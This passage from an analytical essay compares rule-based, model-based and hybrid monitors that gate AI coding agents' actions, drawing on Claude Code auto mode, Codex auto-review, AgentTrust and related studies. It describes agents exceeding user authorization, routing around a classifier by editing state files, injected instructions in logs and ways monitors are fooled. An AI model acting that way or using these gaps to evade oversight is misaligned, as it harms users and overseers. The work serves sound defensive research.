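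Anthropic defends the classifier by comparing it with what users would otherwise do. Its engineers accept in a later article on containment that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", which is much the same point that Willison makes against classifiers. A 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

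### Newer figures and outside tests

Anthropic's newer figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether the 17% has improved. With the extra facts about repositories and unsaved work, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, down from 12%. In a study that compared it with human reviewers, it blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks they designed to be difficult. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine work on servers and software deployments. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which systems the agent should touch or how much damage it might do. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized.

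Part of the reason is that many of the actions never reached the classifier. Agents made 36.8% of the changes by editing files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without a check. For instance, when the usual command-line tool for a clean-up task was missing, they achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

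Ji and colleagues describe their workload as fundamentally different from Anthropic's and see no contradiction between the results. That seems fair, because few everyday requests are as ambiguous as theirs. Still, a monitor most needs to understand the user in ambiguous cases, and this one was wrong on two-thirds of the harmful ones. That is a poor result for a design whose main claimed advantage is understanding the user. They published in April, so the figures describe an early version.

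Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with substitute models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Their first benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a careless agent would cause a specific harm, such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a monitor and in 14.8% with auto mode. CARE, a checker that relies on fixed rules and consults a model about unclear cases, did about as well at 15.0%.

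The second benchmark hides the harm inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. In one task, the user asks for a database migration with the command "make migrate". The project's Makefile defines that command to run the migration but also delete three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had asked for. Over 102 such tasks, harm occurred 71.6% of the time without a monitor and 62.7% with auto mode.

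Wu and colleagues then gave the classifier better information. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment and runs the command there with the network disconnected. The model receives a short report of what changed and decides whether the changes fit the request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In the migration task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, and all the tables survived.

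When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same agent and judging model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Each hidden-tool task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool, so the judging model could not tell the two apart without a report. In separate runs outside Claude Code, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without a report and 1.0% with one.

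These results are the best evidence that learned monitors can judge the effects of an action, provided they are shown those effects. A rule could use the same report, for example by forbidding any build command that deletes source files, but it would also block a user who wanted those files deleted. This is why Wu and colleagues leave the final decision to a model. Caper has considerable limits. It cannot undo anything that leaves the test environment, so it has to keep the network off or simulate it. A malicious program might also detect the trial run and act harmlessly until it ends, and neither benchmark included such an attack.

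### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's reviewer, a second Codex agent, decides on far fewer actions than Anthropic's classifier and gets more information about each. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer handles requests to leave the sandbox, such as commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites.

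The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore see that a job number came from a query, which Anthropic's classifier can't. But it also reads text an attacker may have planted and the agent's explanations, which may be biased.

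If the reviewer refuses a request, the agent is told why and told not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It must find a substantially safer route or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure recall, so Trębacz and colleagues built synthetic ones. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injections.

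The second figure covers only injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer let most of these extra cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If so, some of the "misses" are disagreements about how serious an action must be to count as harmful, and any monitor that weighs severity will produce such disagreements.

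Comparing OpenAI's 90.3% with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught doesn't show which product is better. Anthropic tested on real mistakes by its own agents, while OpenAI used invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The two reviewers also receive different information.

OpenAI reports that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user hadn't approved, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. In its documentation, OpenAI advises against relying on the reviewer to make up for a badly configured sandbox. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, it recommends adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

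### Training a monitor on a written policy

Both companies rely on a general-purpose model and a good prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a smaller model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy written in ordinary language. It starts from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters.

The training data came from 698 simulated business scenarios, each with a database and a set of tools that the researchers could reset. The policies belonged to ten families, including limits on amounts, permitted hours, access to one's own records only and approval by two people. In every violation in the test sets, the agent used a permitted tool but broke a condition on its use, so a monitor that checked only for forbidden tools would have caught none of them.

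In each of ten training rounds, a Claude model drew on an archive of attack strategies to write requests designed to produce either compliant or violating calls. A second Claude model, which wasn't given the policy, acted as the agent and proposed the calls. The simulator ran them, and ordinary code checked whether they broke the policy, discarding any case it couldn't settle. A language model then used the recorded outcomes to label the remaining calls, and Qwen trained on equal numbers of compliant and violating ones. Strategies that produced new successful attacks were added to the archive for the next round. Qwen classified each call from the request, the call itself, the policy, the tool's description and the state of the database beforehand, without seeing the outcome, as it would in real use.

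Shang and colleagues tested the result on 187 new scenarios from domains that appeared in training and 67 from domains that didn't. The violation rate below is the share of attempts to cause a violation in which at least one forbidden call went through. The refusal rate is the share of harmless tasks in which the agent refused or the monitor blocked something.

| | Violations, familiar domains | Refusals, familiar domains | Violations, new domains | Refusals, new domains |
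|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the policy | 98.5% | 0% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Agent told the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen monitor before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen monitor after training | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Telling the agent the policy prevents most violations, and the trained monitor prevents around 40% of those that remain while refusing slightly fewer harmless tasks. In the new domains, that means 12 violations instead of 20, so the exact size of the gain there is uncertain. Adding an untrained monitor wasn't enough, since the same Qwen model let through more violations before training than an agent that was only told the policy.

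The "new domains" also share a simulator and the same ten families of policy with the training data, so they are less new than the name suggests. On VIOLA, an outside collection of recordings of several agents working together, training reduced the miss rate from 27.1% to 18.8%. But the trained monitor blocked at least one call in two-thirds of the harmless recordings. There were only 18 of those, with many calls in each, so the rate is rough, but a company could hardly deploy a monitor that blocked harmless work this often.

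A line of code can reliably enforce a $500 limit. But Shang and colleagues argue that companies often have a policy in prose and no code to match, and that code can enforce a requirement only after someone has encoded it and supplied the facts it needs. Where complete checks exist, they say, companies can use them directly. Their results favour a trained monitor over instructions to the agent, but they didn't compare it with such checks, so the results don't show whether it works better than rules.

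### One model judging another

Critics often object that all these systems use one language model to catch the mistakes of another. Backslash Security concluded that auto mode is almost certainly better than the inattentive user it replaces, but questioned whether people should trust AI to secure AI.

A learned monitor may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent mistakes 5% of dangerous commands for safe ones, and proposes a dangerous command only when it has made that mistake. A monitor with the same error rate but unrelated errors would miss about 5% of the dangerous commands the agent proposed. A monitor that made exactly the same errors would miss all of them, because the agent would already have filtered out every dangerous command the monitor could recognise. A monitor's recall on a general test set can therefore overstate its recall on commands from an agent that makes similar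 errors.

Current products give some grounds for this worry. Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model, and if the default model is unavailable, Claude Code can fall back on the same model running the session. OpenAI's reviewer is another Codex agent.

The main reply is that the same model can reach a different decision when it has a different job. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it tends to treat a refusal as another obstacle. The reviewer gets no credit for finishing the task and only decides whether one action should run. Anthropic adds a second separation by restricting what its classifier reads, so the classifier never sees the agent's reasoning for a bad action or a planted instruction that misled the agent. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's updates, so it depends more on the separation of roles.

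Wu and colleagues offer some support for having a separate model judge an agent's actions. They tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what each of its commands changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. On the hidden-tool tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs, but harm remained in 35.3% of the 102. Caper, which gives similar information to a separate model, left harm in 6.9% when it ran in the same software. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outside judgment, because Caper's judge was a different model from the agent and decided before the changes became permanent.

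*AgentPolicyForge* provides only limited evidence on whether a Claude monitor is worse at judging a Claude agent. Shang and colleagues tested monitors from several developers on a Claude agent, and the Claude monitor showed no obvious disadvantage. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 let through 10.5% of violations in the familiar domains and 14.5% in the new ones, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna let through 16.6% and 13.8%. But the agent in these tests broke the policy because nobody had told it what the policy was, and a monitor that has read the policy won't share that kind of mistake. Shang and colleagues are also concerned that the calls and labels in their training data may carry Claude's biases, because Claude models wrote the requests, proposed the calls and judged them.

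Separate roles and restricted inputs help least when the mistake concerns the user's words, because the agent and the monitor both read them. When Anthropic's classifier treated "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, it repeated the agent's misreading even though it had no access to the agent's reasons. *Ajar* (2026) shows how strongly the user's message can affect a monitor's decision. To test auto mode on a set of prepared tool calls, the researchers put the instruction to make each call in the system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives before the user's message. When they moved the same instruction to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A monitor designed to follow the user's wishes should often behave this way, but it then offers little protection when the user unknowingly asks for something dangerous.

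Using a monitor from a different developer would make it less likely that the agent and monitor share the same errors of judgment, but it would not supply facts that both models lack. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, and the classifier still allowed most of the harmful commands because the damage was in files it never saw.

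## The case for combining them

People who favour combining rules and models accept many of each side's criticisms of the other. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, write that restrictions in ordinary software lack the context a versatile agent needs and can block too much useful work. They add that a model's judgment remains open to prompt injection and offers no firm guarantee. They conclude that neither is enough alone and propose combining fixed limits around the agent with model-based defences.

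The fixed limits come from a policy engine, which checks whether an action is irreversible or involves money, along with its context and the agent's earlier actions. One sample policy blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Another stops the agent from emailing outsiders just after processing data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. Such limits cap the damage even when an attacker has completely misled the agent. But Díaz and colleagues concede that policies for a large range of actions are hard to write. They also point out that when an agent sends an email after reading a document, a simple rule can't easily distinguish a summary the user wanted from a leak of the document.

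The model-based defences include small guard models that search inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, and models that estimate how likely the agent's plan is to end badly. A high estimate can trigger a review of the plan or stricter rules. Díaz and colleagues also list training the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions, though this strengthens the agent rather than monitoring it. They expect models to recognise attacks that fixed rules would miss, but consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

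The paper describes a design but reports no measurements, and its published abstract (Díaz and Olive, 2025) calls the framework "aspirational". Google's developers have since kept to the principle. Two of them, Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong, would leave the reasoning to the model and have the underlying infrastructure enforce strict limits, according to Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

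None of this settles which component gets the last word on a given action, and working systems answer that differently.

### Rules first, and a model for the rest

Claude Code's auto mode combines rules with a classifier. It first applies the fixed rules that allow read-only tools and the user's own permission rules, then the rule that allows edits inside the project folder. The classifier judges everything else, so routine work doesn't have to wait for a model. The disadvantage is that an action allowed by a rule never reaches the classifier, so a careless rule can let harmful actions through unchecked. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any code to run. Auto mode suspends the broad rules and restores them when the user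 switches to another mode. Anthropic describes its list of such rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete.

The classifier decides whether a hard denial applies, so only the consequence is fixed. To get past one, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials, which apply even when an employee asks for the action.

### A model first, with rules that override it

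Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a company that makes workflow software, reverses the order. Its example is content moderation, but Temporal also recommends the pattern for access control and transaction approval. A Claude model decides whether a user's post is safe, needs review or should be blocked. Ordinary code then searches the post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and changes the verdict to "block" if it finds any. In the sample run, the model classified a friendly product review as safe, but the code blocked it because it contained an email address.

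The rules in this recipe can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. Running them first would therefore block the same posts and save a model call whenever a rule applied. Running the model first has the advantage that the log records the model's verdict and reasoning next to the override, so an auditor can see how often the model and the rules disagree, and on what.

### A model that scores, and thresholds that decide

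A model can also return a number and leave the decision to code. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 for this purpose in October 2026. The company trained it from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B to return a probability for each answer in a fixed set, without writing text (Srivastava, *Microsoft-Decision-1*, 2026).

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) uses a model as an action monitor. The model receives the user's task, the material the agent has read and the proposed action. In one example, the user asks for a refund on a damaged $45 item, and the agent proposes to refund $450. The model answers five questions in a single request: whether the action is within the task's scope, whether it is destructive, whether planted instructions caused it, how risky it is, and whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. Fixed thresholds turn the probabilities in its answers into one of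 those three outcomes. A typical check takes about 85 milliseconds, and input costs $0.042 per million tokens.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the actions given a 20% chance of being harmful, about 20% really are. Suppose that letting a harmful action through costs M, that blocking a harmless one costs F, and that p is the probability of harm. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

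(1 − p) × F < p × M, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%. If the model gave a 5% estimate to actions that were harmful 20% of the time, the monitor would let them all through, and the code could not detect the error. The thresholds are as predictable as any rule, but the monitor still counts as learned under the definitions used here because its decision depends on a model's estimate.

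Microsoft's model ranked first in accuracy (83.5%) on the 36 benchmarks the company chose, but third in calibration, according to a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). An independent leaderboard placed it seventh of 14 comparable models. In its announcement of the successor, Decision-1.1 (November 2026), Microsoft reports better calibration and recommends using the scores to decide when to act automatically and when to ask for review. These results are averages over many kinds of decision, so they don't show how often the model misses harmful agent actions.

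### A model that drafts, and a person who approves

A model can also draft rules before any action arrives, as in LEANGUARD and Progent. A person's approval of a drafted rule is more reliable if it is based on evidence. rfxn's *action tiers* describes an approval step of this kind for web servers. The software first runs the server's configuration check on a proposed rule in a sandbox. It then shows the operator the exact change it would write to the file, and the operator can apply the change, ask for the reasoning behind it or reject it. After a rejection, the component that proposed the rule may revise it.

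When the monitor uses an approved rule, it makes only the kinds of mistakes that rules make. In the other arrangements, two checks apply to the same action and their errors combine.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a set of rules misses 20% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, while a model misses 10% and flags 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to misjudge an action whether or not the rules do.

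If either check can block an action, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of the time. But the hybrid also blocks a harmless action whenever either check flags it, so the false-positive rate is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or almost 3%. If both checks must agree to block, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%, but a harmful action gets through whenever either check misses it, so the miss rate rises to 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%.

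| | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 1% |
| Model alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either can block | 2% | 2.98% |
| Both must agree | 28% | 0.02% |

Auto mode's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, although both stages are models. At the rates Anthropic measured, the quick stage would flag 934 of 1,000 overeager actions and the reasoning stage would clear 104 of those, leaving 830 blocked. The reasoning stage therefore cuts false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but also removes about 11% of the correct flags. That 11% is rough, since it comes from about five of the 52 overeager actions in the test.

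Rules that let actions skip the model add to the misses in the same way. If the rules let through a share *a* of harmful actions and the model misses a share *m* of the rest, the total miss rate is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, 36.8% of the agents' changes were file edits that skipped the classifier, and the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check. If harmful changes skipped the classifier as often as changes in general, the formula gives a total miss rate of 81.2%, close to the measured 81.0%. At that rate, the system would have missed more than a third of harmful changes even with a perfect classifier.

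### When the errors overlap

The 2% in the table depends on independence, which is rarely a safe assumption. An action that is hard for one monitor is often hard for the other. If *r* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With miss rates of 20% for the rules and 10% for the model, the square root is 0.12. A moderate correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 3.6 percentage points, raising the combined miss rate from 2% to 5.6%. In the worst case, the rules also miss every action the model misses. The combined miss rate is then 10%, the same as for the model alone, and the rules add only false alarms.

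A rule and a model should share fewer failures than two models do, because they fail for different reasons. A persuasive email can mislead a model, but it doesn't affect a rule that compares two card numbers. The rule and the model still fail together when both lack the same fact. In Wu and colleagues' "make migrate" example, the harm was in a file that neither the rule nor the model receives.

Engineers can also reduce the overlap by giving each check different input. Anthropic argues that the protections from auto mode's injection probe and classifier compound because the classifier never receives the text the probe scans, so an attacker cannot address it directly. The attacker has to write something that gets past the probe and also makes the agent propose an action that looks safe and wanted to the classifier. This is a good reason to expect less overlap, but the checks are not fully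 independent, since an injected action that resembles the user's request would be difficult for both.

### AgentTrust's two hybrids

The most direct measurements come from AgentTrust, a monitor that independent researcher Chenglin Yang built and tested in two versions. Yang's first *AgentTrust* paper (May 2026) describes the original version, which has 170 hand-written rules and software that undoes common ways of disguising a shell command. That version returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send for review or block. Yang counts any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action as a false positive, and "allow" or "warn" on an action that called for a block as a miss.

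The design that Yang later called the naive hybrid had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, review every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and applied the stricter of the two verdicts. Yang expected it to beat the rules alone on every measure. On a set of 300 prepared actions, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false positives rose from 2.3% to 9.0% and overall accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 88.0%.

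The counts behind these percentages are close to what the arithmetic predicts. Of 133 harmless actions, the rules flagged 3, DeepSeek alone flagged 10, and the hybrid flagged 12, one fewer than the sum. Of 129 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 7, DeepSeek alone missed 3, and the hybrid missed 1. If the errors were independent, the expected number of hybrid misses would be about 0.2, but one miss is too little evidence to measure how much the rules and DeepSeek miss the same actions.

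Many of the extra false alarms concerned routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server. DeepSeek lacked information about the project's policies and which systems were for testing, so it tended to flag them. Yang still recommends the naive hybrid where a missed action could destroy production data, and rules alone for interactive programming, where each refusal annoys the user. In a pilot, running the model only when the rules returned "warn" or "review" kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the added false alarms.

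Yang's second paper, also called *AgentTrust* (June 2026), replaces the naive hybrid with a confidence-gated one. The judge can make the rules' verdict stricter only if its reported confidence exceeds a threshold. The table gives the best result on each test set, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge on the 300 actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a separate set of 630.

| | False positives, 300 actions | Misses, 300 actions | False positives, 630 actions | Misses, 630 actions |
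|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 2.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Naive hybrid | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Gated hybrid | 2.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The rules' miss rates differ slightly from those in the first paper because Yang reran them under a stricter procedure. The well-known contrast between the two hybrids, 9.0% false positives against 2.1%, mixes two test sets. On the 630 actions alone, the gate cut false positives from 4.8% to 2.1%, while misses rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. Some of this smaller improvement may be due to the change of judge from DeepSeek to Claude.

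Comparing the gated hybrid with its own parts makes a more persuasive case. Of the 630 actions, 344 called for a block. The rules alone missed 21 of these (6.1%), Sonnet alone missed 27 (7.8%), and the hybrid missed 3 (0.9%). If the rules' and Sonnet's errors were independent, the hybrid would be expected to miss between 1 and 2, so the two evidently missed mostly different actions.

These results come from a single author's tests on curated actions, with no live traffic and no attackers adapting to the monitor. Yang had also added rules to cover actions in the 630-action set that the original rules missed, which inflates the scores of the rules and every hybrid built on them. The confidence thresholds were set by hand and differ between developers' models. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 19.7% of the harmless actions in the larger set, against 1.1% for Sonnet, so it needs a stricter threshold.

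### Precedents in intrusion detection

Both ways of combining checks have precedents in intrusion detection. SRI International, a research institute in California, built a system called IDES that learned each user's habits and flagged departures from them. Neumann, Valdes and colleagues describe a second component that held rules about known weaknesses and kinds of break-in. They thought integrating the two made the system comprehensive, because it could respond to both familiar attacks and unfamiliar behaviour.

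Its successor, NIDES, ran on a separate machine and analysed activity records from many computers in real time. SRI's *Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System (NIDES)* calls its statistical profiles and its expert rules "complementary detection units". SRI had been working on combining the two for years when Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1995) summarised the project in *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)*. According to SRI's history of the project, NIDES added a component called the Resolver to combine the two units' results. A hybrid needs a component like this because otherwise a person has to deal with the alarms from both detectors.

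Later work used learning to remove alarms instead of adding them. *Using Adaptive Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2004) used a learned classifier to sort a detector's alerts into true and false ones. Pietraszek developed the approach further in a doctoral thesis, *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (2006). Auto mode's reasoning stage does the same job and has the same limits.

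*ATLANTIDES*, by Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle, checks alarms about incoming traffic against a second source of evidence, the server's output. If the output shows nothing unusual, the alarm is more likely to be false. Caper applies a similar idea to agents by showing a model the effects of a command before deciding on it.

### What a weak layer does to a strong one

One objection to hybrids is that a weak layer creates false confidence. The earlier calculation holds only if adding one check leaves the other unchanged, but people may loosen the model because they trust the rules. In the earlier example, the rules miss 20% and the model misses 10%. If a team loosens the model until it misses 40%, and the errors are independent, the hybrid misses 8%, which is only slightly better than the original model alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the hybrid misses about 14%, which is worse than the original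 model alone. OpenAI similarly advises against using its reviewer to make up for a badly configured sandbox.

The usual reply is to restrict what the weak layer can decide. Yang's first paper tested a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked but flagged none of the harmless ones. As an extra check that could only block, the list would have added no false alarms on that test and might have caught actions the other layer missed. If the list had to agree before anything was blocked, the hybrid would have missed at least 88.4%. Yang also tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails framework, set up with a prompt for judging actions. It missed nothing but flagged 96.2% of the harmless actions, so letting it block actions would have made the agent almost useless.

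The other objection is that a hybrid inherits its parts' flaws, as happened in Yang's own tests. On a third set of 189 actions, designed to differ from those the rules were written for, the rules flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions and missed 52.9% of those that should have been blocked. The judge could only make verdicts stricter, so it could not cancel the rules' false alarms. The hybrid was about 78% accurate, compared with about 85% for the best judge alone. Yang proposes letting the judge decide on unfamiliar traffic and treating the rules as advice. That gives up the guarantee that made rules attractive, and someone has to notice when the traffic has changed.

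Errors can also pass from the model to the rules. Yang's second version turns some of the judge's verdicts into new rules, so that the system needs the judge less often. In a simulation that replayed recorded verdicts, the share of actions sent to the judge fell from 50% to 44%. But if a mistaken verdict becomes a rule, the system will repeat the mistake until somebody removes the rule.

Yang found a similar problem when the judge used a memory of its own past verdicts. Only 70% of the stored verdicts were correct, and the memory raised accuracy on the hardest cases only from 70% to 72%. Yang then stored a verdict only if a second model agreed with it. This check raised the share of correct entries to 97% and accuracy to 84%, but it required a second model call for each candidate verdict and discarded 38% of the candidates.

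## Which harmful actions each kind of monitor can recognise

Critics of rules make two claims about coverage. The first is that rules are incomplete, because an agent will eventually propose a dangerous command that nobody wrote a rule for. That is certainly true, but somebody can then add the rule. The second is that rules can't stop some harmful actions without also stopping harmless ones that look exactly the same. If so, more work on the rules won't help, and a model has to classify these actions.

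Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper argues for the stronger claim and is unusual in having tried to test it.

### Fixed tokens and intent

Yang divides dangerous actions into two types, lexical and semantic. A lexical action is dangerous because of a fixed piece of text that harmless actions almost never contain, such as the command to delete everything from the top directory down, or a setting that makes private cloud storage readable by anyone. A semantic action closely resembles a harmless one, and the right verdict depends on where the data is going, what it contains or why the agent wants it. The paper gives five pairs of such harmful and harmless actions. One involves Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers and stores passwords and keys as "secrets".

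| Tool | Harmless twin | Harmful twin |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | Send usage figures to the team's own service | Send cloud credentials to an attacker's server |
| Web request to approved storage | Upload a finished program | Upload stolen secrets to a path the attacker controls |
| Database query | Read 100 rows to answer a question | Export the whole user table to an outside program |
| Kubernetes command | Read a secret to debug a failing service | Read the same secret to steal it |
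| Package installer | Add a widely used package | Add a lookalike that runs an attacker's code |

According to Yang, when a harmful action closely resembles a harmless one, a pattern broad enough to catch the harmful action will also catch the harmless one, and a pattern narrow enough to spare the harmless action will miss the attack. To see whether more rules would help, Yang added to the original 170, which already covered cloud accounts, Kubernetes, databases and files that hold credentials. Yang used a set of development examples to write the new rules, which covered cloud services, Kubernetes and the automated pipelines that build and deploy software, and then tested them on 189 separate actions. A second person labelled the 189 actions without seeing Yang's labels and mostly agreed with them.

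The table shows how often each monitor returned exactly the right verdict out of allow, warn, review and block.

| Kind of action | Yang's label | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Fixed token | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and settings | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud accounts and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Network transfers | Intent | 52% | 65% | 83% |
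| Build and deployment pipelines | Intent | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | Intent | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Logs and system metrics | Intent | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | Intent | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All 189 actions | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

Accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not change in three of the categories that depend on intent. Opus scored between 78% and 86% on those three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did about as well as Opus overall, at roughly 84%. The weaker models scored lower, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 76% and DeepSeek at 70%. DeepSeek also flagged 31% of the harmless actions, a higher share than the rules did.

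### Problems with the experiment

Yang calls the limit on rules "structural". The results don't support that.

The added pack covered cloud services, Kubernetes and pipelines, so there was no reason to expect it to improve verdicts on database queries or software packages, two of the three categories that showed no change. A pack of database rules would have been a fairer test.

Yang's name for the third category, logs and system metrics, includes the word "benign", which suggests that the category contains many harmless actions that look suspicious. Yang's first *AgentTrust* paper describes a policy engine in which the strictest matching rule takes precedence, so a new rule can't clear a harmless action that an existing rule already flags.

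The labels are also inconsistent. Yang classes network transfers and pipelines as intent-dependent in the results table, but elsewhere in the paper lists both among the categories with stable signatures. The added rules improved results on these two categories by 13 and 12 points. The categories are small, averaging about 24 actions each, so one action changes a category's score by around four points. Yang warns against reading much into small differences between categories.

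The paper gives little attention to the result that most challenges its stronger claim. The added rules cut the miss rate from 52.9% to 33.3%, which fits a fall from 46 misses to 29 out of 87 actions that should have been blocked, while the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4%. Yang argues that on twins, rules can only reduce misses by causing more false alarms. If so, removing more than a third of the misses on a set made up mostly of twins should have raised the false-positive rate.

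Yang also reports that a rule set with four extra rules, which match made-up web addresses from the earlier tests such as evil.com, still scored only 47.6%. Yang describes this set as tuned as hard as possible to the data, but four such rules don't show how well a determined author could do.

The experiment shows fairly convincingly how incomplete rules can be in practice. The original rules scored 95% on the 630 actions that Yang had partly written them for and 48% on actions that might plausibly occur elsewhere. An error analysis in the first paper supports this. Of nine wrong verdicts, four involved commands hidden under several layers of encoding and three involved lookalike packages, which a rule could catch if it had a database of package names. Only two needed context that the rules lacked. One of those was a command that uploads whatever another program feeds into it, so the data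 can't be identified from the command's text.

### Two identical strings

Yang's best argument, which doesn't depend on the experiment, is that when a harmful action and a harmless one are the same string, "no function of that string can separate them." This is correct, and it applies equally to language models and rules.

Suppose a monitor receives the same input for a harmful action and its harmless twin, and flags that input with probability *p*. For a rule, *p* is 0 or 1. For a model whose answers vary, *p* can be anything in between. On such pairs, the monitor's false-positive rate is *p* and its miss rate is 1 − *p*. These always add up to 100%, however intelligent the monitor is.

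So if Opus is right about 86% of database actions, its inputs for the twins must differ. The text differs in four of Yang's five pairs. The web requests go to different servers or paths, the database queries have different text, and the lookalike package has a different name. Only the two Kubernetes commands are identical. Wherever the text differs, a rule can in principle use that difference to tell the twins apart. For example, an allowlist of destinations separates the first pair without any understanding of intent.

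Yang answers this for the database pair by arguing that a rule could forbid the export command, but databases offer many ways to export a table, and an agent could also read the table a page at a time. This is a good objection, but it shows only that the list of rules would be long and probably incomplete.

The monitors may also have received different information. The rules match patterns in the action's text, while the judge's prompt, as printed in the first *AgentTrust* paper, has fields for a plain-language description of the action and for its context. If the second version used a similar prompt, some of the gap between 48% and 85% comes from this information rather than from judgment, and the results don't separate the two effects.

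### Reading a secret to debug and reading it to steal

The Kubernetes pair is the one where the command alone doesn't show whether the action is harmful. In an invented version, a user asks an agent why the checkout service can't log in to its database. The agent proposes to read the secret named checkout-db, which holds the login details. In another session, the user asks for a summary of the same service's error logs. An attacker has planted an instruction in the logs to read checkout-db and post it to a web address, and the agent proposes the same command to read the secret.

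A monitor that receives only the command has to treat both sessions alike. Here is what else it could receive.

| Extra fact | Debugging | Theft | Can a rule use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Fix a database login | Summarise some logs | Only if someone has turned the request into a labelled task |
| The secrets this service uses | Includes checkout-db | Includes checkout-db | Yes, but it doesn't separate the two |
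| Where the secret's name came from | The service's own configuration | The error logs | Yes, with provenance tracking |
| What the agent does next | Tests the login inside the cluster | Sends the secret to an outside address | Yes, with a rule about sequences |

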